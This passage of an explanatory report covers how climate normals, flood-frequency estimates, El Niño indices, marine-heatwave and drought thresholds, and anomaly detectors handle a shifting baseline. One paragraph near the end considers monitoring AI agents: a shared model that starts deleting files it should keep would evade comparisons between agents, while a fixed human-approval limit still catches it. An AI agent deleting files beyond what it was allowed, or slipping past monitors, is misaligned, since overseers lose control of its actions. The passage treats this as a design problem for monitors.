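With *g* = 0 and τ = 1, this is the formula above. Correlated years contain less independent information, so the best period becomes longer and the estimate gets worse. For a trend of 0.05σ a year, raising *g* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the best period for estimating the current normal from about ten years to 12 or 13, and the squared error almost doubles, from 0.15 to 0.29. Looking ten years ahead raises the squared error more, to 0.56 even without correlation, and shortens the best period to about six years. Livezey and colleagues treat a squared error above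 0.25 as unacceptable, since the typical error is then more than half the ordinary variation between years.

### Optimal climate normals

An optimal climate normal is an average over the number of recent years that gives the best forecasts. Huang, van den Dool and Barnston (1996), in *Long-Lead Seasonal Temperature Prediction Using Optimal Climate Normals*, looked for that number in temperature records from 344 areas covering the United States between 1931 and 1993. The method uses only the past record for each season. To test a ten-year period, for example, a researcher forecasts each winter in the record as the average of the ten winters before it, then compares the forecasts with what happened. The US Climate Prediction Center adopted ten years for temperature and 15 for rain and snow.

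The method needs no theory of why the climate is changing, but searching for the best averaging period can mislead. Wilks (1996), in *Statistical Significance of Long-Range Optimal Climate Normal Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts*, points out that choosing the best of up to 30 periods involves many comparisons, so the chosen period will look more accurate than it is. If periods from five to 12 years have almost the same expected error, as in the example above, chance will largely decide which one performs best at a particular place. A researcher should therefore test the chosen period on later years that were not used to choose it.

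Livezey and colleagues instead calculate the period for each record from its trend, noise and correlation between years. This removes the search but requires estimating the trend, which the original method was meant to avoid.

The average lags whatever period the forecaster chooses. Even with the best period, eight years, the estimate in the example is too cold by 0.135°C on average, and this error has the same sign every year. Livezey and colleagues find that optimal climate normals begin to fail when the normal moves by half to one standard deviation per decade, or when the trend is more moderate but the forecast is for many years ahead.

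### Straight lines and hinges

A forecaster can remove the lag by fitting a straight line to the last *k* years and extending it to next year. If the trend really is linear and the noise is independent, the expected squared error is

2σ²(2*k*+1) / [*k*(*k*−1)].

The trend β does not appear in this formula because the line follows it, but the slope is hard to estimate from a few noisy years. With ten years of data, the line's error in our example is 0.117, more than twice that of a ten-year average. The line needs 22 years of data to have a smaller error than the best average. If the trend were only 0.01°C a year, the line would need 46 years.

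The estimated trend also depends on where the line starts. Livezey and colleagues warn against fitting a trend to a whole record or to an arbitrary part of it. Most of the warming in the United States had happened since the mid-1970s, so a line through 40 to 100 years of data would underestimate the recent rate. But the winters of 1976–77 and 1977–78 were unusually warm in the west and brought record cold to the east, so a line that starts in 1976 or 1977 overstates the warming in the east and understates it in the west.

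Their solution is the hinge fit, which assumes that the normal was constant from 1940 to 1975 and has changed at a steady rate since:

normal = *a* up to 1975,

normal = *a* + *b*(year − 1975) after 1975.

The fit uses a record going back to about 1940 and the date of the hinge. Least squares gives the values of *a* and *b* that fit the record best, and the end of the sloping line is the current normal. The 35 or so years before the hinge set the level at which the warming started, though they can't show the rate of warming by themselves. Fixing that level prevents a few odd winters in the 1970s from tilting the line.

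The year 1975 comes from global observations and climate model simulations rather than the local record. Both suggested that modern warming began in the mid-1970s. Livezey (2014), in *Tracking Climate Change*, traces the idea to 1998, when he wanted to separate the effects of El Niño on US seasonal forecasts from those of climate change.

Livezey and colleagues calculated how many years ahead each method stays within their limit for acceptable error. For a trend of 0.05σ a year and uncorrelated noise, the hinge stays within the limit for 14 years, a line through 30 years of data for seven, and an optimal climate normal for three. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.3, the hinge stays within it for four years and the other two methods for one year each. At a correlation of 0.5, none of the three methods has an acceptable error.

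These results assume that the warming continues at the same rate. The next table applies the formulas to three cases, each with independent noise of 0.5°C. In the first, the climate is stable for 36 years and then warms by 0.03°C a year for 29 years. In the second, the climate never changes. In the third, it warms as in the first but stops warming ten years before the end of the record. The table shows the expected squared errors for next year's normal.

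| Method | Steady warming | No trend | Warming stopped ten years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year average | 0.225 | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| 15-year average | 0.074 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 8-year average | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Line through the last 30 years | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| Hinge fit | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.058 |

The hinge is best if the warming continues and worst if it has stopped. The 15-year average is never far from the best, so it is a sensible choice for someone who does not know whether the warming has stopped.

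Real records can be hard to classify. Livezey and colleagues found that winter temperatures in north-central Montana, and in an area covering the Sierra Nevada and the Californian desert, seemed to have levelled off over the previous 20 years. As a result, the hinge gave a higher normal than a ten-year average did. They thought this might be noise but could not rule out a real regional difference.

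### Tests on US temperatures

*Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes* (Wilks and Livezey, 2013) compared 11 alternatives to a 30-year average that is updated every year. It used each method to predict US seasonal temperatures from 2006 to 2012. The 15-year average had the lowest squared error overall, while hinges fixed at 1975 did well in spring and summer.

The ranking depended on data quality. A weather station's record can shift because the station moves, its instruments change or a town grows around it. Climatologists remove such shifts by comparing neighbouring stations, a process called homogenisation. For Broken Bow, Nebraska, Livezey and Hanser found a cooling trend before this correction and a warming trend after it. Livezey reports that the 15-year average was by far the best method on uncorrected regional averages. On corrected station data, the hinge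 and the 15-year average each came first in five of the 12 combinations of region and season. A method that extends a trend will also extend a false one, so uncorrected data affects it more than it affects an average.

The test period also mattered. Livezey and Hanser note a major interruption in the warming of US winters, especially in the west, from 2007–08 to 2010–11. That is close to the third case in the table, in which a 15-year average does best. Seven years that include such an interruption are not enough to show that the average will always do best. Still, the result is more credible because Livezey invented the hinge and helped run a test in which another method ranked first.

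Livezey and Hanser estimate that since the early 1990s, in the roughly one quarter of places and seasons with the strongest warming, the hinge has been much less biased than a short average, with about the same total error. For winters at Minneapolis–St Paul airport, the hinge gave a current normal almost 1°F warmer than the 15-year average did. Wilks and Livezey suggest using a hinge where the trend is strong enough and the 15-year average elsewhere.

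The tests also included more flexible hinges. Allowing the climate to warm or cool before 1975 made little difference. Fitting the hinge year separately to each noisy record made predictions substantially worse than using 1975, which was based on global evidence, although the separate fits must have matched the past at least as well.

### Using part of the trend

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between ignoring a trend and extending it in full. Proietti and Giovannelli (2025), in *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*, propose a method that can use any fraction of it:

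normal = recent average + λ × trend adjustment.

The trend adjustment is the difference between the value at the end of a fitted line and the plain average, and λ sets how much of that adjustment is added to the average. At λ = 0 the result is the plain average, and at λ = 1 it is the full trend estimate. A smaller λ leaves more of the lag but adds less noise from the estimated slope.

For yearly data with independent noise, the best fraction is

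λ = *L*² / (*L*² + *V*),

where *L* is the lag error of the plain average and *V* is the variance of the trend adjustment. Suppose that the trend is only 0.01°C a year, the noise is 0.5°C and the forecaster has 30 years of data. The squared error for next year's normal is 0.032 with no adjustment and 0.035 with the full one, but 0.021 with the best λ of 0.47. For a trend of 0.03°C a year, the best λ is 0.89.

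Proietti and Giovannelli compare each month with the same month in earlier years, giving older years gradually less weight. They choose λ and the length of the period together to minimise the estimated squared error, trying every length from 6 to 30 years. Their error estimate allows for correlation over time, which matters because a warm or cold phase in the Pacific can last for many months.

They applied the method to 120 series of sea surface temperature from the part of the Pacific used to monitor El Niño, and to 228 series of tropical winds. For the sea temperatures, the selected λ averaged 0.10 and the period about 29 years, which is almost the same as the official method, and they conclude that the 30-year normal is adequate there. For the winds, the averages were 0.49 and 24 years, and the method selected a plain 30-year average for only three series. A statistical test found signs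 of a drifting level in 55% of the wind anomaly series when they were calculated with official-style normals, compared with 3.5% with the new normals.

That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because a normal that follows the data more closely will remove slow variation from the anomalies whether the variation is a lasting change or a natural swing that will soon reverse. Proietti and Giovannelli don't test whether their normals predict later years better. The method can also go wrong because the best λ depends on the true trend, which nobody knows. In the example with a trend of 0.01°C a year, the slope estimated from 30 years of data has a standard error about as large as the trend itself.

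### Other ways to estimate today's climate

MeteoSwiss has worked with other weather services on a curve that stays as close as possible to a 30-year average at each point but continues to the end of the record, where it gives today's normal. Scherrer, de Valk and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating trends and the current climate mean in a changing climate*, assessed several ways to draw such curves and found local linear regression particularly promising. This method fits a separate straight line around each year, using only nearby years, so it lets the rate of warming change over time and does not need a hinge date. But the estimate is least certain for the present, because there are no later years to use.

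Another approach uses knowledge of what is causing the change. *Estimating present climate in a warming world* combines the observed rise in global temperature with climate model simulations to update old local data. For example, if the simulations show a place warming 1.5 times as fast as the world, and the world has warmed by 0.6°C since the middle of the reference period, the forecaster adds 0.9°C to the old normal. Global temperature is much less noisy than the temperature at one place, so this correction can be more precise than one based on a local trend. The method fails if the simulated local pattern is wrong.

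NOAA's *Supplemental Monthly Temperature Normals* gives estimates for each station under seven definitions of "normal." It leaves users to choose among them and recommends considering the whole range. If all seven lead to the same decision, the user doesn't need to know which is best.

### The dispute over stationarity

Water engineers often have to look much further ahead, because a dam or bridge may stand for a century. They usually design for a rare event such as the 100-year flood, the flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. In the traditional method, they take the largest flow in each year of the record, fit a probability distribution to these values and assume the same distribution will apply in the future. This assumption is called stationarity.

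In *Stationarity Is Dead*, a short article in *Science*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that human-made climate change was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow so much that stationarity should no longer be the default assumption in water planning. They called for models whose probabilities change over time. The article also had influence outside hydrology. Arguez and Vose (2011), in *The Definition of the Standard WMO Climate Normal*, cite it as evidence that nobody can take the stationarity of climate statistics for granted, and add that nobody ever should have.

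Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) replied in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* that this confuses change with nonstationarity. Stationarity, they argue, is a property of a mathematical model, not of a river. A stationary model can produce decades of high flows followed by decades of low ones if wet years tend to cluster. Calling a process nonstationary is a stronger claim, because it means the distribution changes as a known function of time. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to state the function and explain why it will continue to hold.

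Part of this argument is about words, but clustering also has a practical consequence. If years are independent, the average of *n* years has a standard error of σ/√*n*. In a common model of long-term clustering, the standard error is instead

σ / *n*^(1−*H*),

where *H* is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as the clustering gets stronger. With *H* at 0.8, a century of data determines the average only as well as about six independent years would. What looks like a clear trend over 50 years may then be part of a long natural swing.

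Researchers can make the same mistake with temperature data. In *Modeling and assessing climatic trends*, Craigmile and Guttorp (2017) use US temperatures to show that assuming independent errors can make a trend look statistically significant when it isn't. This doesn't cast doubt on global warming, which has a known cause and appears in many independent records. For global temperature, they find that a "bent cable", two straight lines joined by a smooth curve, fits better than a single straight line.

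### Floods whose probability changes over time

A flood model can include a trend by letting one or more of its parameters depend on the year. In a simple version, the logarithm of each year's largest flow follows a normal distribution with a constant standard deviation *s* and a mean of *m* + *ct* in year *t*. The 100-year flood in year *t* is then

exp(*m* + *ct* + 2.33*s*).

Suppose that the median yearly maximum is 1,000 cubic metres per second and that *s* is 0.5. The 100-year flood is then about 3,200 cubic metres per second. If flows grow by 0.5% a year, the chance that a year's maximum will exceed that level rises from 1% now to 3.4% in 50 years. The chance that a bridge will face at least one such flood during those 50 years is 64%, but an engineer who wrongly assumed stationarity would calculate 39%.

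But the engineer has to estimate the growth rate. With 50 years of independent data, the estimate's standard error is about 0.5 percentage points a year, as large as the growth rate. The next table compares typical errors in estimates of the 100-year flood 50 years after the record ends, assuming that *s* is known.

| True growth in flows | Trend included | Trend ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | factor of 1.45 | factor of 1.46 |
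| None | factor of 1.45 | factor of 1.07 |

Including the trend barely helps if the trend is real and does a lot of harm if it isn't. But if flows are growing, an engineer who ignores the trend will nearly always build too low, while one who includes it is about equally likely to build too low or too high. Since a failed dam usually costs more than an oversized one, this bias is a good reason to add a safety margin even when the trend is too uncertain to extrapolate.

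Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reached a similar conclusion from real data in *Stationarity is undead*, which re-examined published studies of three American rivers. Once they included uncertainty about both the form and the size of the trend, the time-varying models gave no practical improvement in estimates of extreme floods. They recommend such models only when a well-defined mechanism explains the change and the evidence goes beyond a single river's record. Otherwise, they prefer a stationary model with a realistic range of uncertainty that allows for clustering.

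The critics are persuasive about what a single record can support, and the result for hinge years fitted to individual temperature records supports them. But they do not show that flood risks are constant, and using a stationary model for the next 50 years is also a forecast. Milly and colleagues are right that past records alone may be a poor guide when the climate is changing for a known reason.

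### Current practice in the United States

Bulletin 17C, the federal guidelines for estimating flood frequency (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), keeps stationarity as the default. An analyst fits a log-Pearson type III distribution to the yearly maximum flows and assumes that the distribution doesn't change over time. The guidelines allow parameters that vary with time if there is enough scientific evidence to quantify the effect of a changing climate, and the analyst must document and justify the method.

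For heavy rain, NOAA is moving away from that default. Its Atlas 14, which engineers use to design drains and culverts, assumes a stationary climate. NOAA designed the successor, Atlas 15, in two volumes. The first allows for trends in past observations, and the second uses climate models to estimate how the frequency of heavy rain will change.

The difference is reasonable, because extrapolation is easier to justify for rain than for floods. Warmer air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree, so there is a physical reason to expect heavier downpours. Flood flows also depend on snowmelt, dams and how wet the ground already is, so the effect of warming can differ in size and even direction between rivers.

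### When to extrapolate a trend

The work on both temperatures and floods supports extending a trend into the future only if it has a known cause that will continue to act, or if there is enough data to estimate it well. A known cause can justify extrapolation even when the local record is short. If a city paves over half of a river's catchment, engineers can calculate the extra runoff without waiting 50 years for a trend to appear in the floods. The cause also indicates when to stop extrapolating, since the runoff will level off once there is no land left to pave.

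Data from many places can substitute for data from many years. If 25 rivers shared the same growth rate and their floods were independent, pooling them would reduce the standard error of the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points a year. A trend of 0.5% a year would then be clear. In practice, rivers in the same region flood in the same storms and may not share a trend, so the gain would be smaller.

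A forecaster who lacks both a known cause and enough data can still use a recent average, which adapts to change without assuming that the change will continue. Averaging over 10 to 15 years is reasonable for yearly temperatures like those in the examples. For other quantities, including the base rates used to grade AI forecasters, the right length depends on how noisy they are and how they drift. Rare floods need a longer record because a 15-year record has only a 14% chance of containing a 100-year flood.

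## Thresholds for the abnormal when normal conditions shift

Many monitors raise an alarm when a measurement is too far from its usual value. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, the alarm goes off 2.3% of the time. If the mean then rises by half a standard deviation and nobody changes the threshold, the alarm goes off 6.7% of the time. The rate for an alarm set two standard deviations below the old mean falls from 2.3% to 0.6%.

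The rarer an alarm is meant to be, the larger the relative change in how often it goes off. The same rise in the mean roughly doubles the share of values above the old 90th percentile, from 10% to 22%, but makes an alarm set at three standard deviations more than four times as common.

If the monitor is meant to detect faults, most of the extra alarms are false. Suppose 1% of cases are faults and the monitor detects 90% of them. When the mean rises by half a standard deviation, precision falls from 29% to 13%, even though faults are no rarer than before.

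### Fixed, moving and relative references

An operator can compare each measurement with a fixed reference, which always uses the same past period, or a moving reference, which uses the most recent data. Another option is a relative reference, a comparison group measured at the same time, such as other machines of the same type.

Suppose the mean rises by 0.05 standard deviations a year and the operator starts with the average of the last 30 years as the reference. That average is already 0.775 standard deviations too low, so an alarm set at two standard deviations goes off 11% of the time in the first year. If the operator never updates the reference, the alarm goes off 61% of the time after another 30 years. If the operator updates it every year, the rate stays at 11%, because the average lags by the same amount each year. Averaging over the last ten years instead of 30 reduces the rate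 to about 5%.

A relative reference has no such lag. If 20 machines in a hall all run hotter during a heatwave, comparing each one with the average of the others removes the effect of the heatwave immediately. This works only if the comparison group shares the change in normal conditions but not the fault. If a bad software update makes all 20 machines overheat, each still matches the others and no alarm goes off.

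### The Oceanic Niño Index

Climate agencies recently switched to a different kind of reference for monitoring El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific that returns every two to seven years and changes rainfall across much of the world. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Governments and aid agencies use official declarations of both to decide when to prepare for droughts and floods.

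For many years, NOAA's main measure was the Oceanic Niño Index (ONI). It is the three-month average sea surface temperature in the Niño 3.4 region of the equatorial Pacific, minus a 30-year average for the same time of year. A value of +0.5°C or more indicates El Niño, and −0.5°C or less indicates La Niña. The historical record counts a full episode only if the index meets the threshold for at least five consecutive overlapping three-month seasons. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses a stricter threshold of 0.8°C in either direction.

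Whether a past season crosses the threshold depends on the choice of 30-year average. In *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events*, L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues (2024) classified every season since 1950 using several different averages. (ENSO, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, is the whole cycle.) The cool average for 1931 to 1960 gave more and longer El Niños and fewer La Niñas, while the average for 1991 to 2020 gave more and longer La Niñas. L'Heureux and colleagues object that a warmer average calculated 70 years later should not change how we classify what people lived through in the 1950s.

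NOAA reduced this problem by comparing each past year with a 30-year period centred close to it. But a period centred on the present would need future data, so recent years had to share an average that lagged behind. NOAA updated the averages every five years, and each update changed the index for the latest 15 years.

WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026) puts the warming of the tropical oceans at about 0.11°C per decade, or 0.33°C over 30 years, which is two thirds of NOAA's 0.5°C threshold for El Niño and La Niña. If the Niño 3.4 region warmed at that rate for 30 years and the index kept its old baseline, the index would reach +0.5°C when the water was 0.17°C warmer than its new normal, but would not reach −0.5°C until the water was 0.83°C colder. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.8°C, the El Niño and La Niña ranges would go from 27% of values each to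 42% for El Niño and 15% for La Niña.

The La Niña of 2016–17 was a borderline case. The index only just passed −0.5°C, so NOAA declared a La Niña but the Australian Bureau initially did not. The WMO reported that winds, rainfall and other effects were typical of a moderate La Niña, and that the conflicting signals affected early warnings for East Africa. By June 2017, crop failures, livestock deaths and worsening hunger had affected 26.5 million people in the Horn of Africa.

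WMO plausibly argues that a clearer signal could have led to earlier action, but the briefing gives no evidence of what aid agencies would have done differently. According to the briefing, unusual temperatures in the Indian Ocean also contributed to the drought. The weather agencies' different thresholds also explain part of the confusion. NOAA classifies a value of −0.6°C as La Niña, but the Australian Bureau does not, whatever reference they use.

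### The relative index

In 2021, van Oldenborgh and colleagues proposed a relative index in *Defining El Niño indices in a warming climate*. It compares the Niño 3.4 region with all tropical oceans at the same time. L'Heureux and colleagues simplified the calculation, and NOAA made their version its official measure on 1 February 2026. The Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI) is

RONI = (ONI − *T*) × σ(ONI) / σ(ONI − *T*),

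where *T* is the average anomaly of the tropical oceans between 20°N and 20°S and σ is a standard deviation.

Subtracting *T* also removes some of the El Niño's warming, because the Niño 3.4 region is part of the tropics and an El Niño gradually warms other oceans too. The ratio at the end is a scaling factor that restores the original spread, so agencies can keep their old thresholds. It differs by season and is largest from March to May, when the warmth has spread furthest.

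Suppose the factor is 1.2, the ONI is −0.4°C and the tropics as a whole are 0.3°C warmer than their 30-year average. The RONI is then (−0.4 − 0.3) × 1.2, or −0.84°C. These conditions are neutral under the ONI but pass even the Australian threshold for La Niña under the RONI.

Strong events usually keep their classification, but their ranking can change. The 2023–24 El Niño was among the five strongest on the old index and is tenth on the new one. The 2015–16 event, once the strongest on record, is now roughly level with those of 1982–83 and 1997–98. The winters of 2024–25 and 2025–26 were neutral on the old index but count as La Niñas on the new one.

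The present El Niño is very strong on either index. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a status report from 30 November, gives a RONI of 2.0°C for August to October. In the Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), forecasters give about a 60% chance of a three-month value of at least 2.5°C. That would be the highest since 1950, and background warming could not explain it as it helped to explain the 2015–16 record.

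A physical reason to prefer the relative index is that tropical air rises and produces rain where the water below is warm compared with the average sea surface temperature across the region. This is because the temperature of the upper air depends on that average and is nearly the same throughout the tropics. Uniform warming therefore doesn't shift rainfall the way El Niño does.

L'Heureux and colleagues tested this by checking which index better matched observed rainfall. The relative index explained about 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in winter rainfall in parts of eastern Australia and the southern United States. The gain was modest and didn't appear in every region and season. But it is better evidence for the relative index than a more stable historical record alone, because an index can be stable and still be useless for understanding droughts or floods.

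### Limits of the relative index

Subtracting the tropical average removes the effect of warming only if the Niño 3.4 region warms at the same rate as the rest of the tropics. Stockdale (2026), in *Measuring the strength of El Niño*, explains that otherwise the index still depends on the reference period. He accepts this because a lasting change in the temperature pattern would also change winds and rainfall. L'Heureux and colleagues are more cautious and say that forecasters would need to re-evaluate the index if the rates diverged significantly.

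In the long record, the tropical average has warmed somewhat more than the Niño 3.4 region, which even cooled slightly from 1991 to 2020. The relative index therefore tends to drift downwards, although this trend was statistically significant in only one of three datasets. This cooling also means that WMO's account of El Niños made stronger by local warming doesn't fit the last few decades well. For those years, the link to rainfall is a stronger argument for the new index than the need to correct an outdated normal.

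Other oceans can also affect the relative index. If the tropical Atlantic warms, the index falls even if nothing has changed in the Pacific. Absolute temperatures still matter, as Stockdale points out, because warmer water evaporates faster and supplies more moisture for rain. Two El Niños with the same RONI can have different effects if one happens in a warmer world.

Climate models are also slightly worse at predicting the relative index in the first half of the year, especially in spring. The correlation between forecasts and observations is about 0.1 to 0.3 lower than for the old index, but the difference is statistically significant only for some models and lead times.

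Van Oldenborgh and colleagues suggested that warming trends had inflated the old index's skill, much as they can for other temperature forecasts. But when L'Heureux and colleagues removed the trend from the forecasts, skill rose slightly, so trends can't be the full explanation. The tropical average is easier to predict in spring, probably because other oceans warm some months after an El Niño peaks. Subtracting that average leaves a harder quantity to predict, so a lower score on the new index doesn't mean the models have become worse.

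Past values of a relative index can still change. NOAA switched to a newer version of its sea temperature dataset in August 2026 because the old one was being discontinued, and it published values from both versions. L'Heureux and colleagues had found that datasets disagree about some past events and that the relative index reduces these disagreements only modestly.

### The dispute over marine heatwaves

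Oceanographers have not reached a similar agreement on marine heatwaves. Under the most common definition, a marine heatwave is a period of at least five days when the sea is warmer than the 90th percentile for that place and time of year. Most studies calculate the percentile from a fixed period, often 1982 to 2011.

*Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt* (Amaya, Jacox and colleagues, 2023) argues for a moving reference. It cites an official US report that the Gulf of Maine was in a marine heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. To exceed the old 90th percentile that often, temperatures would have to average about 2.1 standard deviations above the old normal. Readers of the report could not tell how much of this came from the gulf's rapid long-term warming and how much from unusual heat that year. The difference matters to a fishing fleet, which might stop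 fishing for a few weeks during a short heatwave but move to new grounds if the warming is permanent.

Amaya and colleagues would reserve "marine heatwave" for temperatures that are extreme by recent standards and use "total heat exposure" for comparisons with a fixed threshold. *Marine heatwaves definition duel heats up*, a reply in the same journal, objects that a moving reference would make heat extremes and their effects appear to be barely changing, even though the damage to marine life is increasing.

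In *Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025), researchers from both sides later compared the options. They simulated daily sea temperatures with a realistic warming trend and counted the days above the 90th percentile. With a fixed reference, the share of days above the threshold rose from 10% until nearly every day was a heatwave. With a reference based on the previous 30 years, it rose from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100. It stayed above 10% because the 30-year average lagged behind current temperatures, and it rose because the warming accelerated.

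Removing the warming trend before calculating the percentile kept the share at 10%, but only when the trend removed was the correct one. Subtracting a straight line from a curved trend created false changes in heatwaves.

A moving percentile also hides some real changes. If temperatures became more variable, the 90th percentile would rise too, and about 10% of days would still exceed it. The heatwaves would be more intense but no more frequent. Someone using a moving percentile therefore can't tell from the number of alarms whether extremes have become more common.

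Both sides of the dispute are right about some kinds of harm. Corals bleach when the water gets too hot, and a recent run of hot years doesn't make the next one harmless. Short-lived species, such as market squid, may adapt to gradual warming but not to a sudden jump. Smith and colleagues recommend a fixed reference for organisms that adapt little and a moving one for those that adapt quickly. They also describe a threshold that rises as fast as a species adapts, for species where biologists have estimated that speed.

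A moving reference based on the last 30 years therefore also assumes that the species, or the people who depend on it, can adapt within a few decades. Such a reference can also be misleadingly reassuring. If a heatwave kills the most sensitive species, the remaining ones tolerate heat better, and the reference may describe their risk accurately while leaving out the loss.

### Drought categories and disaster aid

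The choice of reference can also determine who receives money. The US Drought Monitor is a weekly map with five categories, from "abnormally dry" to "exceptional drought", and some federal aid to farmers depends on them. One such programme paid livestock owners more than $2.5 billion in 2012.

Exceptional drought should occur in any one place no more than 2% of the time. But if conditions become half a standard deviation drier, it will occur 6% of the time. Dartmouth reports that Zhiying Li and colleagues found exceptional drought had become common in observations from 2000 to 2022. Li points out that the thresholds don't change with the climate.

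Because severe droughts are rare, experts have traditionally recommended using at least 60 years of data. Simulations of a common rainfall index, which expresses rainfall in standard deviations from normal, show that this advice can fail when the climate changes. In a stable climate, the index's typical error falls from 0.16 with 30 years of data to 0.08 with 90. But when rainfall changes as it has at Clemson, South Carolina, the error rises from 0.18 with 30 years to 0.49 with 90. The best record length varies by place, and is under 30 years at Spokane, Washington, and over 30 at Huron, South Dakota.

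The length of a real record also affects how abnormal a month looks. At 65% of US weather stations, extremely dry months in the summers from 1991 to 2020 looked worse when compared with the whole record, usually over 70 years, than with the latest 30 years. This difference may exaggerate the effect of climate change. The months were extreme relative to the whole record, and a severe drought makes up a larger part of a 30-year record, so it will look less unusual there even in a stable climate. Extremely wet months also looked more extreme in the longer record at 94% of stations, which fits this explanation.

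Where the climate is getting drier, an old reference period turns emergency aid into a regular payment. Where it is getting wetter, farmers may not qualify after a year that is much drier than they now expect. A moving reference period fixes both problems but withdraws aid from a drying region as its losses become normal, which is harsh unless ranchers have had time to reduce their herds or change their crops. Neither kind of average helps much with a reservoir, which runs short when there is less water than its designers planned for, even if the last 20 years have been just as dry.

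### Matching the reference to the harm

These cases suggest choosing the reference according to what causes the harm. Some harm depends on an absolute level, some on a sudden departure from recent conditions, and some on the difference from other places or machines. The same rule applies to automatic monitors.

| Purpose | What matters | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting corals with a known heat limit | Absolute temperature | Fixed |
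| Deciding on a short pause in fishing | Departure from recent temperatures | Moving |
| Predicting how El Niño will shift rainfall | Difference from the rest of the tropics | Relative |
| Preventing a motor from overheating | Absolute temperature | Fixed |
| Noticing a sudden rise in network traffic | Departure from recent traffic | Moving |
| Finding one faulty machine during a heatwave | Difference from similar machines | Relative |

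A moving reference prevents many false alarms after a harmless change, but it can also hide a slow fault. Suppose a pump's temperature rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day and the monitor compares each reading with the average of the last 30 days. An alarm set at two standard deviations goes off 11% of the time, and one set at three goes off only 1.4% of the time, however long the rise continues. Yet after 100 days the pump is five standard deviations hotter than when the fault began. An operator can catch both kinds of problem by using a moving reference for sudden changes and a fixed limit for slow ones.

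Some detectors are designed to keep faults out of their reference data. MemStream, for example, stores a set of recent readings and adds a new one only if it looks normal enough. This keeps out a sudden fault, but a slow one can still enter because each reading is close to the last. The filter can also reject readings that are normal under new conditions if the change is too abrupt.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes another difficulty, "drift-anomaly ambiguity". A fault that keeps recurring can look like the start of a new normal pattern, and readings during a harmless transition can look like faults. *MORA* (2026) uses a longer stretch of data to try to separate the two. If a reading is unusual by the old standard but plausible given what came before it, the method gives it a lower anomaly score. This should help with ordinary drift, but the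 slow fault in the pump also fits what came before it. The data alone can't show whether a lasting change is harmful, so someone has to know what temperature the pump can tolerate.

Monitors for AI agents face a similar problem. Suppose a company raises an alarm when an agent deletes an unusual number of files, and a new version of the agent takes on longer tasks and deletes more. Comparing each agent with others doing similar work would account for the harmless part of the increase. But if all of them run on the same model and it starts deleting files it should keep, none will stand out. A fixed limit on how many files an agent can delete without human approval would still work in that case.

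### Do detectors need continual updates?

Developers often assume that an anomaly detector for a changing data stream must keep updating itself. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 19 methods that learn once from an initial batch of data and 10 that continue to update. The benchmark, StrAD, contains 200 real time series from 17 datasets, including medical signals, factory sensor readings and spacecraft data.

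The methods that learned only once did significantly better in most settings, often by a wide margin. Parrino and colleagues found that normal behaviour changes in 73 of the 200 series. On TSB-drift, a subset made up of such series, the gap narrowed, but the updating methods still didn't do better.

These results don't show that updating is useless, because the methods that update differ from the others in more than whether they update. Most of them come from research on isolated outliers, while real anomalies often last for a while and are visible only as a pattern. Testing the same method with and without updates would isolate the effect of updating. The changes in normal behaviour were also often limited, affecting fewer than a quarter of the measured variables in ten of the twelve datasets that contained any.

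A detector that learns only once can still adjust to a new normal. In StrAD, such methods keep their parameters fixed but may use the most recent readings as input. One that predicts the next reading from the last few can follow a gradual rise without retraining. It would then handle harmless drift well, but it could miss a slow fault, as a moving average does.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

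An operator can update a detector's threshold without changing the rest of the detector. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a simple way to do this for forecasts. Conformal methods turn a model's prediction into a range that should contain the next value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They collect the model's past errors and make the range wide enough to cover 90% of them. If conditions change, the old errors are a poor guide to new ones, and the range may miss far more than 10% of values.

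Gibbs and Candès correct the width after every outcome. If α is the target share of misses, α*ₜ* is the share used to set the range at time *t*, and err*ₜ* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, each value that falls outside the range lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each value that falls inside raises αₜ by 0.0005 and narrows the next range slightly. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, and the width settles only when about one value in ten falls outside.

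This holds in the long run for any kind of drift. If misses keep occurring, α*ₜ* eventually falls below zero and the range becomes infinitely wide, which makes another miss impossible. Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (*T*γ).

With the values above and a starting α₁ of 0.1, the limit is 0.018 after 10,000 steps but 0.18 after 1,000, so the guarantee is weak over short periods. A larger γ speeds up adaptation but makes the width vary more.

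Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with a target of 90% coverage. With a constant α, coverage sometimes fell well below the target, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the constant version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

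A steady miss rate is the goal for a forecaster who wants calibrated ranges, but it can be dangerous in an alarm system. If an operator treats every value outside the range as an anomaly, the method will still flag a share α of values in the long run, even if real events become much more common.

Suppose a monitor's scores for ordinary cases have a standard deviation of 1, events score 3 points higher on average with the same spread, and the monitor is meant to raise an alarm on 5% of cases. The next table compares a fixed threshold with one fully adapted to each base rate.

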